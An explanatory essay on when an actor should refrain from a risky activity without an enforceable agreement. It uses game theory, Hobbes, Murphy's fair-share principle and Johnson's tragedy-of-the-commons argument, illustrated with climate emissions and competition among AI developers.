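# When to refrain from a risky activity if no binding agreement makes others refrain

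## The problem: a shared risk and no enforceable agreement

Some activities, such as burning fossil fuel or building a technology that its makers might not be able to control, benefit the person or firm that carries them out but put everyone at risk. Where a government can forbid or tax the activity, the ethics are fairly simple, since each actor should obey the rule and argue for a better one if it is too lax. The ethics are harder when no authority can make everyone stop, and an actor who holds back gives something up while others carry on. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does better by going ahead, or fears holding back alone, though all would be better off if all held back. The moral question is what one person, firm or state owes to everyone else while no agreement can be enforced.

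A woman with a long commute wonders whether to give up her car. Driving saves her an hour a day, but her car's carbon dioxide adds to warming that affects people everywhere, including her. She knows that most of her neighbours will keep driving whatever she does. If she takes the bus, she loses the hour and the climate hardly changes.

A firm can face a similar choice. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the initial training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six months to a year. Nothing obliged those rivals to wait. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why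 Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that each week a company holds back, its competitors can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. So none of them wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer.

### Two games with ten actors

Suppose ten actors each choose once, without knowing the others' choices, whether to go ahead with some activity. Each actor who goes ahead gains 3 but imposes a loss of 1 on each of the ten, including itself. The numbers can stand for money or expected losses, where a small chance of catastrophe counts as the size of the loss times its probability.

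An actor who goes ahead gains 3 and bears 1 in damage from her own activity, so she ends up 2 better off than if she had held back, however many others go ahead. She gets 2 instead of 0 if nobody else does, and −7 instead of −9 if all nine others do. So each actor who considers only her own total goes ahead. When all ten do, each gains 3, loses 10 and ends at −7, whereas each would have ended at 0 if they had all held back.

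Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation tried the game out on colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name to explain it to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells and offers them terms. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the two-player game by a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: going ahead alone, everyone holding back, everyone going ahead, and holding back alone. In the ten-actor version, those outcomes are worth 2, 0, −7 and −9.

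An agreement need not include all ten actors to improve matters. If four could bind one another to hold back while the other six went ahead, each of the four would end at −6 instead of −7. Three would only break even. But any one of the four would do better still by going ahead while the other three held back, ending at −4.

In a variant with one assumption changed, a single actor who goes ahead does all the damage. Everyone loses 10, and further actors add nothing to the loss. A dangerous pathogen would be like this if its escape from one laboratory were enough to cause the full harm. Going ahead still earns an actor 3. If all nine others hold back, she gets 0 by holding back and −7 by going ahead, so she prefers to hold back. If at least one of the others goes ahead, she gets −10 by holding back and −7 by going ahead, so she prefers to go ahead.

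| Others who go ahead | First game: hold back | First game: go ahead | Second game: hold back | Second game: go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −10 | −7 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −10 | −7 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 | −10 | −7 |

The second game is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, everyone holding back and everyone going ahead, because no actor can gain by changing course alone in either one. Everyone prefers the outcome in which all hold back, but it is difficult to reach.

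In this form of the game, an actor who goes ahead gets −7 for certain. If she holds back, she gets 0 if all nine others also hold back and −10 if they do not, so holding back is better on average when the chance that all nine do so is above 30 percent. If the nine choose independently, each must be about 87.5 percent likely to hold back to reach that threshold, whereas a single rival would need to be only 30 percent likely. If each of the nine is as likely as not to go ahead, the chance that all hold back is 1 in 512. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a lake that one polluter would spoil, with the same even odds for each resident, and concludes that only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

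### Why the advice differs

Someone who wants all ten to hold back in the assurance game should build trust among them, perhaps through inspections or a public promise to hold back if the others do. Penalties are unnecessary because an actor who is sure the others will hold back doesn't want to go ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reassurance doesn't help, because an actor who learns that all nine others will hold back still gains 2 by going ahead. She will hold back only if something changes her payoffs, such as a fine of more than 2, or if she cares about the harm she does to other people.

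For an actor who does care about the others, the prisoner's dilemma is in one way the easier of the two games. Holding back loses her 2, but it spares each of the nine others a loss of 1, whether or not anyone joins her. She can be confident of doing some good, so she need only ask whether she is obliged to accept the loss. In the assurance game, whether her restraint does any good depends on the others. If they all hold back, her restraint spares them a combined loss of 90. If even one of them goes ahead, she loses 3 by holding back and helps nobody.

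It is often hard to tell which game people are in. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, replied that if some companies stopped, others would have a financial interest in continuing and getting ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies that Rodriguez describes, each unwilling to slow down first, could be in either game. It depends on what a company would do if it were certain that every rival had stopped. A company that would stop too needs assurance, while one that would use the chance to pull ahead needs to face a penalty. Companies have a reason to say they would stop whether or not they would, so we can't tell from their statements alone.

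Both examples also simplify. Real actors choose repeatedly and can see what others did last time. The harm from each act may be too small to notice. One can of rubbish, for example, makes no perceptible difference to a lake, though a thousand may ruin it. Total abstention is also not always ideal. In the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, each herdsman adds cattle to an open pasture because he keeps all the income from them while all the herdsmen bear the damage. But leaving the pasture ungrazed would waste it. For grazing, as for many emissions, holding back means cutting down to a level that would be safe if everyone kept to it, and people can disagree about what that level is.

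### Agreements, compliance and kinds of duty

A binding agreement is one whose terms someone enforces, so that each party can rely on the others to comply. Many agreements lack such enforcement. The Paris Agreement on climate change is voluntary, as Juvshik points out, and the United Nations cannot enforce it. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord on AI at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists some of its voluntary steps: internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward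 stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026).

A promise of that sort could be enough in an assurance game if it made each company confident that the others would refrain, but in a prisoner's dilemma it restrains only those who mind breaking their word. Amodei, who signed the accord, evidently doubts that it will be enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying two months later that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

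Without enforcement, the usual result is partial compliance, in which some actors do what a moral principle requires and others do not. Suppose all ten actors in the first game ought to hold back, but only four do. Those four might be required to keep holding back as before, required to do more to make up for the other six, or free to stop.

Much depends on whether the duty is to aid or not to harm. A duty to aid requires an actor to protect or benefit people in need or danger, including danger the actor did not create. A duty not to harm requires an actor not to injure or endanger people by its own conduct. Most moral philosophers regard duties not to harm as stricter and less sensitive to what other people are doing. A passer-by who has pulled two children from a river while others stood and watched may have some complaint about having to go back for a third, but a driver cannot defend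 driving drunk by pointing out that half the other drivers are drunk too. Restraint in the first game looks like the driver's duty, because each actor who goes ahead adds to everyone's losses. In the second game, a latecomer adds no further harm once somebody else has gone ahead, so the comparison with the driver is much weaker.

### Hobbes on security and obligation

Hobbes gives an early answer to the moral question in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living with no common power over them. Even those who would be content with little have reason to strike first, because they cannot trust the others to leave them alone. They can still work out by reason some rules for staying alive, which he calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace. The second is to give up one's claim to do whatever one likes, provided that others will do so too. If they will not, he sees no reason for anyone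 to do so alone, since that would be to expose oneself as prey, "which no man is bound to".

Hobbes generalizes this in Chapter 15. The laws of nature always oblige *in foro interno* (in conscience), so everyone must want them to take effect and make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to that end. They oblige *in foro externo* (in outward action) only where there is enough security that others will observe them. A person who behaved modestly and kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". But anyone who has sufficient security that others will keep the rules, and breaks them anyway, is seeking war.

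The security Hobbes has in mind comes from a sovereign who punishes. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he writes in chapter 17, and without a common power any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement that neither side has yet carried out. But he argues that once one party has performed, the other has reason to perform too, because nobody knowingly accepts a promise-breaker as an ally. Going first can therefore oblige others, though nobody has to take that risk.

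This rule, to hold back if the others will and otherwise look after yourself while working for peace, closely fits the assurance game. It fits the two opening cases less well, because Hobbes excuses people from holding back when doing so would ruin them. The commuter who takes the bus loses only an hour. A firm that delays for six weeks loses part of its lead, and could use Hobbes's argument only if it showed that this loss threatened its survival. States have a better claim to the argument. Hobbes himself compared sovereigns to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses disarmament in such conditions to illustrate an especially nasty kind of dilemma, in which one holdout can leave the rest worse off than if nobody had disarmed. In the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma, a lone holdout leaves the others at −1, far better than the −7 they would get if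 nobody held back.

Moreover, in Hobbes's state of nature, everyone is a potential enemy of everyone else. But most people endangered by a warming climate or a careless laboratory are not competing with anyone and have threatened nobody, so an actor's fear of its rivals does not obviously excuse endangering them.

### Four answers

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that duties of beneficence require each actor to do the share it would have if everyone did their part, but not to do more because others do less. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that the duty is to support a collective agreement that would bring everyone's use down to a sustainable level, because cutting one's own use alone will not save the resource. Advocates of unilateral restraint reply that an actor should hold back without waiting for such an agreement, either because adding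 to the danger is wrong in itself or because its example may lead others to do the same. All three views conflict with the argument that a careful actor may continue because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. Amodei (2026) reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the overall risk and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

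## Murphy's compliance condition: a fair share and no more

The view that an actor owes a fair share and no more comes from a debate about charity. In Peter Singer's best-known example, a lecturer on the way to give a talk sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will muddy the lecturer's clothes and delay the talk, but almost everyone agrees that the lecturer must do it. Singer concludes that we ought to prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone with money to spare is in the lecturer's position every day, because a donation can save a child in another country. Singer's principle would require them to keep giving until one more gift would burden them as much as it helped somebody else. Murphy calls this requirement the optimizing principle of beneficence.

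Most people find the requirement absurd. In *Against Collective Consequentialism*, DiGiovanni (2012) separates three complaints about it: that it takes too much from the giver, that it crowds out the friendships and projects she lives for, and that it leaves her hardly any choices. A student drawn to philosophy, for instance, would have to become a highly paid lawyer and give the salary away. Murphy answers that any morality can be this demanding in bad enough circumstances. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance must also take whatever job pays most. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) dismisses the charge of excessive demands as little more than an endorsement of the status quo.

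Murphy himself objects to who bears the burden. If every affluent person gave, none would have to give very much. Since most give little, the optimizing principle requires the few who comply to also make up what the others fail to give.

Even Murphy hesitates to call this unfair in the usual sense, because the optimizing principle makes the same demand of everyone, including the people who ignore it, and we normally call a rule unfair when it treats some people worse than others. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thinks Murphy concedes too much. He imagines a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work and then, when the month is up, demands a second month. The warden is unfair to the prisoners even if he treats them all this way. Horton argues that the burdens of a common task should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, so a principle that shifts them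 onto the people who do contribute is unfair even if it applies to everybody.

### The condition and the principle

In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposed the compliance condition, under which a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person as she expects fewer others to comply with it. He sees doing good as a shared project in which each person has a part, not as a goal that each must pursue alone. In his 2000 book, he extended the condition to every agent-neutral principle, meaning one that gives everybody the same aims. He also specified that the demands on a person must not exceed what they would be "under full compliance from now on", if everything else about her situation stayed the same.

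Murphy designed a principle to meet this condition, which he called the "Cooperative Principle of Beneficence" in 1993 and the collective principle of beneficence in the book. He admits that its final wording, which Lambeth (2003) quotes in full in *The Structure of the Duty of Beneficence*, is "horribly cumbersome". When everyone complies, it coincides with the optimizing principle, and each person must do whatever she can expect to produce the most well-being overall. When some people do not comply, she never has to make a sacrifice that would leave her worse off than she would be if everyone complied from now on. Among the actions within this limit, she must choose the one that will do the most good, although she may sacrifice more if that would do at least as much good. She also does not have to impose a loss on another person that would leave him worse off than full compliance would.

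The limit therefore applies to how much a person gives up and does not determine what she does. Suppose ten neighbours ought to build a footbridge together, but nine stay at home. A rule requiring the tenth to act as if everyone were complying would have her build a tenth of the bridge. Murphy's principle instead requires her to put the same effort into whatever will now do the most good.

The limit also counts losses caused by other people's failure to comply. Many poor people would be much better off if everyone complied, because others would help them. They are already below the full-compliance level, so the collective principle requires no sacrifice from them.

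Because Murphy's condition assumes full compliance only "from now on", past neglect can increase everyone's share today. If famine has spread because rich people ignored it for decades, full compliance from today would still have to deal with the whole famine. DiGiovanni objects that today's compliers must make up for people who did nothing in the past, although Murphy excuses them from making up for people who are doing nothing now. He also asks why someone who gave far more than her share from age 20 to 50 should get no credit for it at 51. Murphy defends his view by arguing that moving part of the burden onto the dead would only mean that less good gets done, since the dead cannot help anyone.

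### Ten helpers and a hundred people

Suppose that a hundred people need help, only ten others can give it, and each rescue takes one unit of the rescuer's money or effort. If all ten comply, each makes ten rescues and gives up ten units. If five of them do nothing, the optimizing principle requires each of the other five to make twenty rescues, provided that the good done by each rescue still outweighs the rescuer's sacrifice. Murphy's principle still requires only ten rescues from each, which leaves fifty people without help.

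| Number who help | Cost to each under the optimizing principle | Cost to each under Murphy's principle | People without help under Murphy's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Because the limit is on each helper's burden, the five can sometimes do better than this. Suppose sixty of the rescues take a third of a unit each and the other forty take two units each, so the total is still a hundred units. Under full compliance, each helper would make six easy rescues and four hard ones. If five helpers drop out, the other five should instead make all sixty easy rescues, which takes twenty of their fifty units, and use the remaining thirty on fifteen hard ones. Seventy-five people then get help, and no helper bears more than ten units.

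Murphy does not forbid anyone to do more than their fair share, and he accepts that his principle leaves some people worse off than they would be if compliers did extra. His critics object to this result. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), a philosophical blog post, grants that givers should not suffer for other people's moral failings, but replies that neither should the people in need, who stand to suffer far more. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, shows why nobody can avoid choosing between the two groups. A just division of duties protects everyone who is entitled to protection and asks no more of each contributor than that requires. If some contributors then fail, either the people who need protection get less than they should or the remaining contributors do more than they should. In the example, Murphy's principle puts the whole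 shortfall on the fifty.

### The second drowning child

The standard objection to Murphy is a variant of the pond case in which two children are drowning and two people are walking by. Each passer-by ought to save one child, but one of them leaves. The other, whom Horton calls Jane, could easily save both children, though her share under full compliance was one. Most people think she must go back for the second child, but the collective principle seems to let her walk away.

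Murphy first replies that his principle limits how much Jane must sacrifice. A second rescue may require so little of her that she would still be at least as well off as under full compliance. If so, and if nothing else she could do would help more, she must save the second child. Since rescues usually require little sacrifice and are likely to succeed, he thinks his principle will support a general habit of rescuing people.

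To try to block this reply, DiGiovanni adds a watch to the case. Jane ruins her shoes saving the first child, which she would have done even under full compliance, but to reach the second she must also ruin an expensive watch, which she would have kept if everyone had complied. He thinks she obviously must still save the second child. However, most affluent people are much richer than they would be under full compliance and could lose several watches before reaching Murphy's limit, so the objection needs someone who is already at that limit. Noggle (2009) describes such a person in *Give Till It Hurts?*. Alice has made every sacrifice that beneficence can require of her when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Muddying her clothes would take her over the limit, so under Murphy's condition she may let the child drown without failing in her duty.

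Noggle also retells Richard Arneson's larger version of the case. A hundred people are drowning, and a hundred bystanders stand next to a hundred life preservers. Ninety-nine of the bystanders don't bother to throw one. Mel throws one, and on Murphy's view she may then stop, although each further throw would take her almost no effort and save a life. Arneson (2004) concludes in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* that neither fairness nor any other limit philosophers have proposed gives a satisfactory reason to reject Singer's argument.

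Murphy also replies that rival principles handle rescues no better. The optimizing principle might require someone to leave the child in the water and keep his suit dry if he could sell the suit and use the money to save ten children in Eritrea. Murphy further suggests that our horror at a person who leaves a child in the water may be a judgement of her character and not of her act. A disposition to rescue people does so much good that we are right to distrust anyone who lacks it, even on an occasion when she owed nothing more. He calls such cases "blameworthy right-doing".

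This last reply is hard to accept, because people who hear the story think that Jane has to go back; they don't merely think less of her for leaving. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, although it would apply to recurring ones. That concession would deal with the pond case, but he would then need a way to tell which emergencies are special.

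Horton revises Murphy's condition by treating the objection to doing more than one's share as an ordinary complaint of unfairness, which should be weak when the extra burden is small and strong when it is large. Jane's complaint about a second rescue is then too weak to matter when a life is at stake. A single helper who faced all hundred rescues would have a much stronger complaint, which might excuse her from some of them. This seems the most defensible form of Murphy's idea, but it no longer sets an exact limit, so no one could say in advance whether each of the five helpers in the example must make twelve, fifteen or twenty rescues.

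### What should set the limit?

Another criticism is that Murphy bases the limit on the wrong facts. The philosopher Tim Mulgan, whose argument DiGiovanni reports, describes an affluent woman named Mary who does not know whether one million, 50 million or 2,500 million people in the world are starving. Her money would feed the same number of people in each case. But under Murphy's principle she owes 2,500 times as much in the worst case as in the mildest, if the number of affluent people stays the same. Her duty also shrinks if China grows rich and more people can give, even if none of them does. Mulgan calls this the "wrong facts objection", because Mary has to find out things that make no difference to what her gift achieves.

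DiGiovanni agrees with Mulgan's conclusion but sees that the argument won't persuade Murphy, who thinks the number of possible helpers matters because it determines what is fair. Someone who already thinks fairness is irrelevant will think that number is irrelevant too. A weaker version of the objection still holds, which is that Mary needs more information to follow Murphy's principle than to follow Singer's, and the information is hard to get.

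Garrett Cullity also believes beneficence has a limit, but he bases it on the giver's own life. We ought to help other people get and keep the things that make life good, such as friendships and projects of their own. It would make no sense to owe people help in getting something it was wrong for them to have. So it cannot be wrong to have these things, and beneficence cannot require anyone to give up so much that they lose them. This limit is the same whether everyone else helps or nobody does. If each of the five helpers could make twenty rescues and still have a good life, Cullity would have no reason to let them stop at ten. Horton notes that Cullity also sets out the argument that the optimizing principle treats everyone alike and so is not unfair. If that is right, Murphy cannot base his limit on fairness in the ordinary sense.

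Noggle's Alice is a problem for Cullity as well, since she could reach Cullity's limit and then meet the child. Noggle would rather have no fixed limit. He wants people to make the welfare of others one of the main concerns of their lives. They could then pass up some chances to help, but could never say that they had finished. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) instead argues that people who find morality too demanding gain nothing by complaining about unfairness rather than the size of the sacrifice.

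### Taking up the slack

Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share to make up for people who do less. Murphy argues that a duty to do this would treat non-compliers as forces of nature whose behaviour nobody could change, when they could start to comply at any moment. The political philosopher David Miller similarly argues that a bystander who walks off is responsible for his own failure, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the path to the pond. Miller thinks it wrong to require the people who have done their part to make up for that failure.

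Lambeth answers that a person can do someone else's share and still press him to do it himself. She treats him as a force of nature if she gives up on persuading him, and she could do that just as easily while doing only her own share. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that we don't usually refuse to help victims of wrongdoing just because the wrongdoer is responsible for them. These replies seem right, because the child needs help now, even if the bystander's blame is a good reason to demand compensation from him later.

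On climate change, Miller accepts that those who have done their part have a "humanitarian obligation" to do more. He denies only that this is a strict duty of justice, which others could force them to perform.

L. Jonathan Cohen, an earlier defender of fair shares, argued in 1981 that if a society's moral code expects generous people to cover for mean ones, the mean ones will conclude that they can safely give nothing. DiGiovanni thinks it at least as likely that people give more when they see others giving a lot, and cites evidence collected by Singer. Even if Cohen were right, the effect he describes would be a stronger objection to announcing a duty to take up the slack than to quietly taking it up.

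Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska both argue that there is such a duty. Stemplowska's argument, which she and Kugelberg restate, accepts Murphy's idea that the duty to rescue belongs to the group. Ten adults stand by a pond where ten children are drowning, and each adult ought to save one. If five adults leave, the group's duty is still to save ten children, so it should be divided again among the remaining five, who now owe two each. To resist this, Murphy has to fix everyone's share at one particular moment. But if one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, no moment is the obvious one. And if one adult saves all ten children without any trouble, the other nine plainly don't still owe a child each, so what each person owes does depend on what others do.

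The problem of timing is more serious for Murphy than the example of the single rescuer. His condition only stops duties from growing when others do less, so he can accept that they disappear when others do more. But suppose we recalculate what full compliance "from now on" requires each time someone has to decide. Once the five who left are too far away to help, they can no longer comply, so full compliance means compliance by the five who are still there, and each of them must rescue two children after all. If we instead keep calculating from the original moment, Murphy has to explain why someone who failed to help a minute ago still counts in the division when someone who failed to help last year does not.

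Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, argue that countries willing to do their part have a reason to make up for others' failure to cut emissions, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. The reason is not conclusive, and they accept that acting on it is unfair to the countries that do so, but they think the good it does can outweigh the unfairness. They also reject the common complaint that a country that does extra falls behind its competitors. A country that does only its fair share while others do nothing falls behind too, so this complaint would excuse it from doing anything. The better complaint is that the country bears a burden it would have escaped if everyone had done their part.

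### When others exceed a shared limit

McLaughlin (2024) describes the idea that the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a single scarce resource, which people hold in common and must share over time. Mulgan's objection has less force against a fair share of such a resource than against a fair share of charitable giving, because nobody can divide a fixed amount without knowing how many people have a claim to it.

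Suppose ten countries can safely emit 100 units a year between them, and each is entitled to 10. Five of them emit 15 each, for a total of 75. The other five could cut their emissions to 5 each and keep the total at 100. They could stay at 10 each, for a total of 125. Or they could decide that the limit no longer binds them and also emit 15 each, for a total of 150.

Schwenkenbecher (2013) argues in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* that the allowance should shrink. At the time, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that annual emissions by 2020 would have to be 8 to 13 billion tonnes lower than countries had promised for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. She argues that countries able to help close this gap had to do so, by cutting more than their share or by paying for cuts elsewhere. She gives two reasons for overriding the complaint of unfairness. Failing to close the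 gap would be an injustice to the people who later suffer from the warming, and no one could undo it. If a lapse can be put right, compliers may reasonably focus on getting others to comply, but cuts made ten years late do not have the same effect as cuts made now. She doubts that the extra burden would be excessive, since every country must eventually bring its emissions close to zero and the countries doing more would only be getting there sooner.

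Hohl and Roser also think that at least some countries could do more than their share, and Stemplowska's way of dividing duties again gives the same result for duties to rescue people. But the other countries can make up for only a limited amount of extra emissions. If the five careless countries emitted 20 units each, the others would have to stop emitting altogether, and if the five emitted any more, even that would not be enough.

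Those who think the allowance should stay at 10 can appeal to Murphy, and to Miller if the question is what others may force a country to do. The philosopher Henry Shue insists that wealthy countries do at least this much. He writes that refusing to do even one's own share is quite different from refusing to do more than one's share until others have done theirs. For individuals, Baatz (2016), in *Reply to Critics*, defends what he calls the fair share argument, which holds that each person has a moral duty to reduce the emissions he or she is responsible for. Schwenkenbecher objects that Murphy's principle suits needs that go on indefinitely but goes wrong here, as it does at the pond, because the chance to prevent the harm will soon be gone.

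It isn't clear that Murphy's own formula keeps the allowance at 10. In the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma described earlier, full compliance leaves everyone at 0. If six actors go ahead, a seventh ends at −4 if she joins them and at −6 if she holds back. Either way, other people's recklessness leaves her worse off than full compliance would, and Murphy thinks beneficence can't demand that much of her. The collective principle alone therefore doesn't require her to hold back. Murphy would add a separate rule against imposing losses on people when beneficence does not require it. That rule might still stop her, depending on whether restraint counts as helping people or as not harming them.

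A rich emitter, by contrast, is probably better off than she would be if everyone complied with the collective principle, even after counting the damage from warming, because full compliance would have her giving a good deal to the poor. She still owes something, but she owes it wherever it will do the most good, which need not be in cutting her own emissions. The commuter who gives up an hour a day to take the bus might do more good by driving and giving the value of that hour to a charity.

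More governments than philosophers defend the third possibility, that the limit ceases to bind. Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5 percent between 2000 and 2020 whatever happened, and by 25 percent if the world reached an ambitious agreement. Schwenkenbecher takes this to mean that Australia would not do its fair share until others did theirs. Johnson reaches a similar conclusion about individuals who use a common resource, though he thinks they have a duty to support an agreement instead of a duty to cut back. Hobbes would release people from the limit if keeping to it would ruin them.

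Schwenkenbecher accepts two excuses for doing less than one's share. A country may withhold its contribution as a punishment if this is likely to make the others contribute, and nobody has to contribute when it would be pointless. If it takes four people to lift a wardrobe and only three are there, none of them has a duty to lift a corner. She thinks neither excuse covers emissions, because each tonne adds to the warming and one country's refusal usually encourages others to refuse. The second excuse does cover the assurance game described earlier, because a single actor who goes ahead does all the damage, and after that the others prevent nothing by refraining.

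Caney doubts that one answer suits everybody. He thinks it implausible to tell a villager in Bangladesh to cut her emissions further because others have not cut theirs, but it might be right to tell a wealthy American to do so. He also lists responses that don't involve the size of anyone's share. People could settle for a less ambitious target, accept policies with worse side effects, such as dams that displace those who live nearby, or change the incentives so that more people comply. Murphy says little about changing incentives. Lambeth sees a danger in that, because if nobody challenges the people who fail to comply, some of those who now do their part may decide that complying doesn't matter much and stop.

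## The duty to work for a collective agreement

For Johnson, the main duty is to try to change what everyone does. He asks whether someone who understands global warming can in good conscience drive a large, fuel-hungry car, or any car at all. He thinks most people would give the Kantian answer that she should use no more of the atmosphere than it could stand if everyone used as much, whatever others actually do. Johnson considers this answer largely mistaken. In his view, she has no duty to limit her own driving as long as no agreement limits everyone's, but she does have a duty to help bring such an agreement about and to keep to it once it exists.

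### Johnson's argument

The argument starts from Hardin's pasture, which overgrazing can ruin. The herders have no agreement about its use, and no single herd is large enough to ruin it alone.

1. In a tragedy of the commons, one person's use does no harm by itself. Only the total does.
2. The only reason to cut back alone is therefore to help keep the total down.
3. Without an agreement, nobody can reasonably expect enough others to cut back too.
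4. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that has no reasonable chance of achieving its purpose.
5. So nobody has a duty to cut back alone.
6. But everyone has a duty to promote the common good, and a collective agreement could save the commons.
7. So everyone has a duty to work for an agreement, and to comply with it once it is in force.

Johnson is pessimistic about other people because of the herders' incentives. With 100 animals on the pasture, a herder who adds one gains 1 and bears about 1/100 in damage to the grass. If she removes one, she loses 1 and gets back about 1/100. All the other herders have the same incentives. Their animals can eat any grass she saves, and a single greedy or unaware herder may be enough to finish it. If she lives off the pasture, holding back may eventually put her out of business and leave the pasture to herders without scruples.

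Johnson describes this as a game with artificial rules. The players care only about what they get from the pasture, and they can communicate only by grazing more or fewer animals. Real people also care about their consciences and reputations, and they can talk, pass laws, and sign treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rules, monitoring and penalties then give each user some assurance that her restraint will not be wasted. A herder who merely cuts back gives up this advantage and communicates only through the size of her herd, as if the rules of the game bound her.

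Johnson agrees with the Kantian that nobody could rationally want everyone to overgraze. It follows that the herders should all cut back together, but not that one should cut back while the rest keep overgrazing. He thinks people miss the difference because they are thinking of cases like rowing in a crew, where each stroke adds to an effort that others are already making. A Kantian could also accept Johnson's own rule, since everyone could adopt the policy of working for an agreement and then keeping it, and the pasture would survive if they did.

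### Harmless herders and fatal pebbles

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that no single user does any harm, and Johnson's own figures count against it. If a herder bears only a hundredth of the damage that her extra animal does, the other users must bear the rest. Likewise, when she removes an animal, she loses 1 and the users as a group gain 1, unless somebody else's animals eat the grass she has saved. The claim therefore depends largely on whether they will, and Johnson admits that carbon dioxide differs from grass in this respect, since one person's cut in emissions gives nobody else a reason to emit more.

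Johnson could reply that one more animal usually makes no difference, because a pasture can absorb a few extra without damage. That may be true of some commons, but it is false of the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each actor who goes ahead causes each of the other nine a loss of 1. Johnson also sets aside cases in which one user can wreck the commons alone, which would exclude a laboratory where a single accident could release a dangerous pathogen.

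Johnson tests his view on a case in which people are throwing pebbles onto a pile that is building up on an innocent man. No one pebble hurts him, but enough of them will crush him, and nobody can save him just by refusing to throw. Johnson's reasoning seems to imply that anyone may throw. He doesn't want to accept this, so he looks for differences between this case and the pasture. One is what people stand to lose by refusing. He is inclined to excuse those who throw because a dictator would otherwise imprison them, though he feels torn about it. He thinks greed for a reward excuses nobody. The difference he relies on most is that people already agree that one must not contribute to killing the innocent. No such agreement covers a commons when it first comes under threat, because until recently everyone could use it freely.

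This is hard to accept, because throwing a pebble would be wrong even in a town where everybody approved of the stoning. Also, the agreement Johnson cites, against contributing to the harm or death of innocent people, is general enough to cover emissions once people know that emissions cause such harm.

Johnson's conclusion would be better based on how much a person loses by holding back alone. A herder who cuts back alone may lose her living, whereas the commuter who takes the bus loses an hour. Johnson himself says that the case for lone restraint gets stronger as the sacrifice gets smaller, since more people are likely to join in and there is less to lose if they don't. His argument is therefore a good defence of people who would suffer a serious loss by stopping, but a much weaker defence of those who would simply prefer not to stop.

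### Justice and precaution

Johnson's duty to organise has a well-known precedent. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes natural duties, which bind people whether or not they have agreed to anything. One of these, the duty of justice, requires us to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us. It also requires us to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves". Rawls attaches no such limit to the duty to comply. Someone might therefore be free to stay out of a campaign for a carbon tax that would ruin them, but still owe the tax in full once it passed. Because the duty covers only just arrangements, it would not extend to a bargain that saved the pasture by driving off the poorest herders.

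Kahn (2014), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson about what the herders should do but adds another reason, which is that their animals are eating the grass. This connects them more closely to the problem than a passing stranger, who also has a duty to promote the common good. Kahn calls the ruin of the pasture an essentially aggregative harm, meaning one that many acts produce together and none would produce alone. Adding a sheep to a lightly grazed field may even improve it. Kahn holds neither the individual herders nor the group responsible for the ruin, because no herder intends it and the herders have no common goal or way of making decisions.

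She still thinks that each herder has a duty not to harm. A flat ban on contributing to such harms would be too strict, because many ordinary actions contribute to them, and refusing to buy goods from poor countries could hurt the people who make them. The herders also feed and clothe their families from the pasture. She therefore proposes a duty to make reasonable efforts to avoid contributing. People who put on a fireworks display may go ahead even though somebody might get hurt, but they must take precautions. For a herder, the best precaution is to try to get an agreement, which could save the pasture without depriving anyone of a livelihood.

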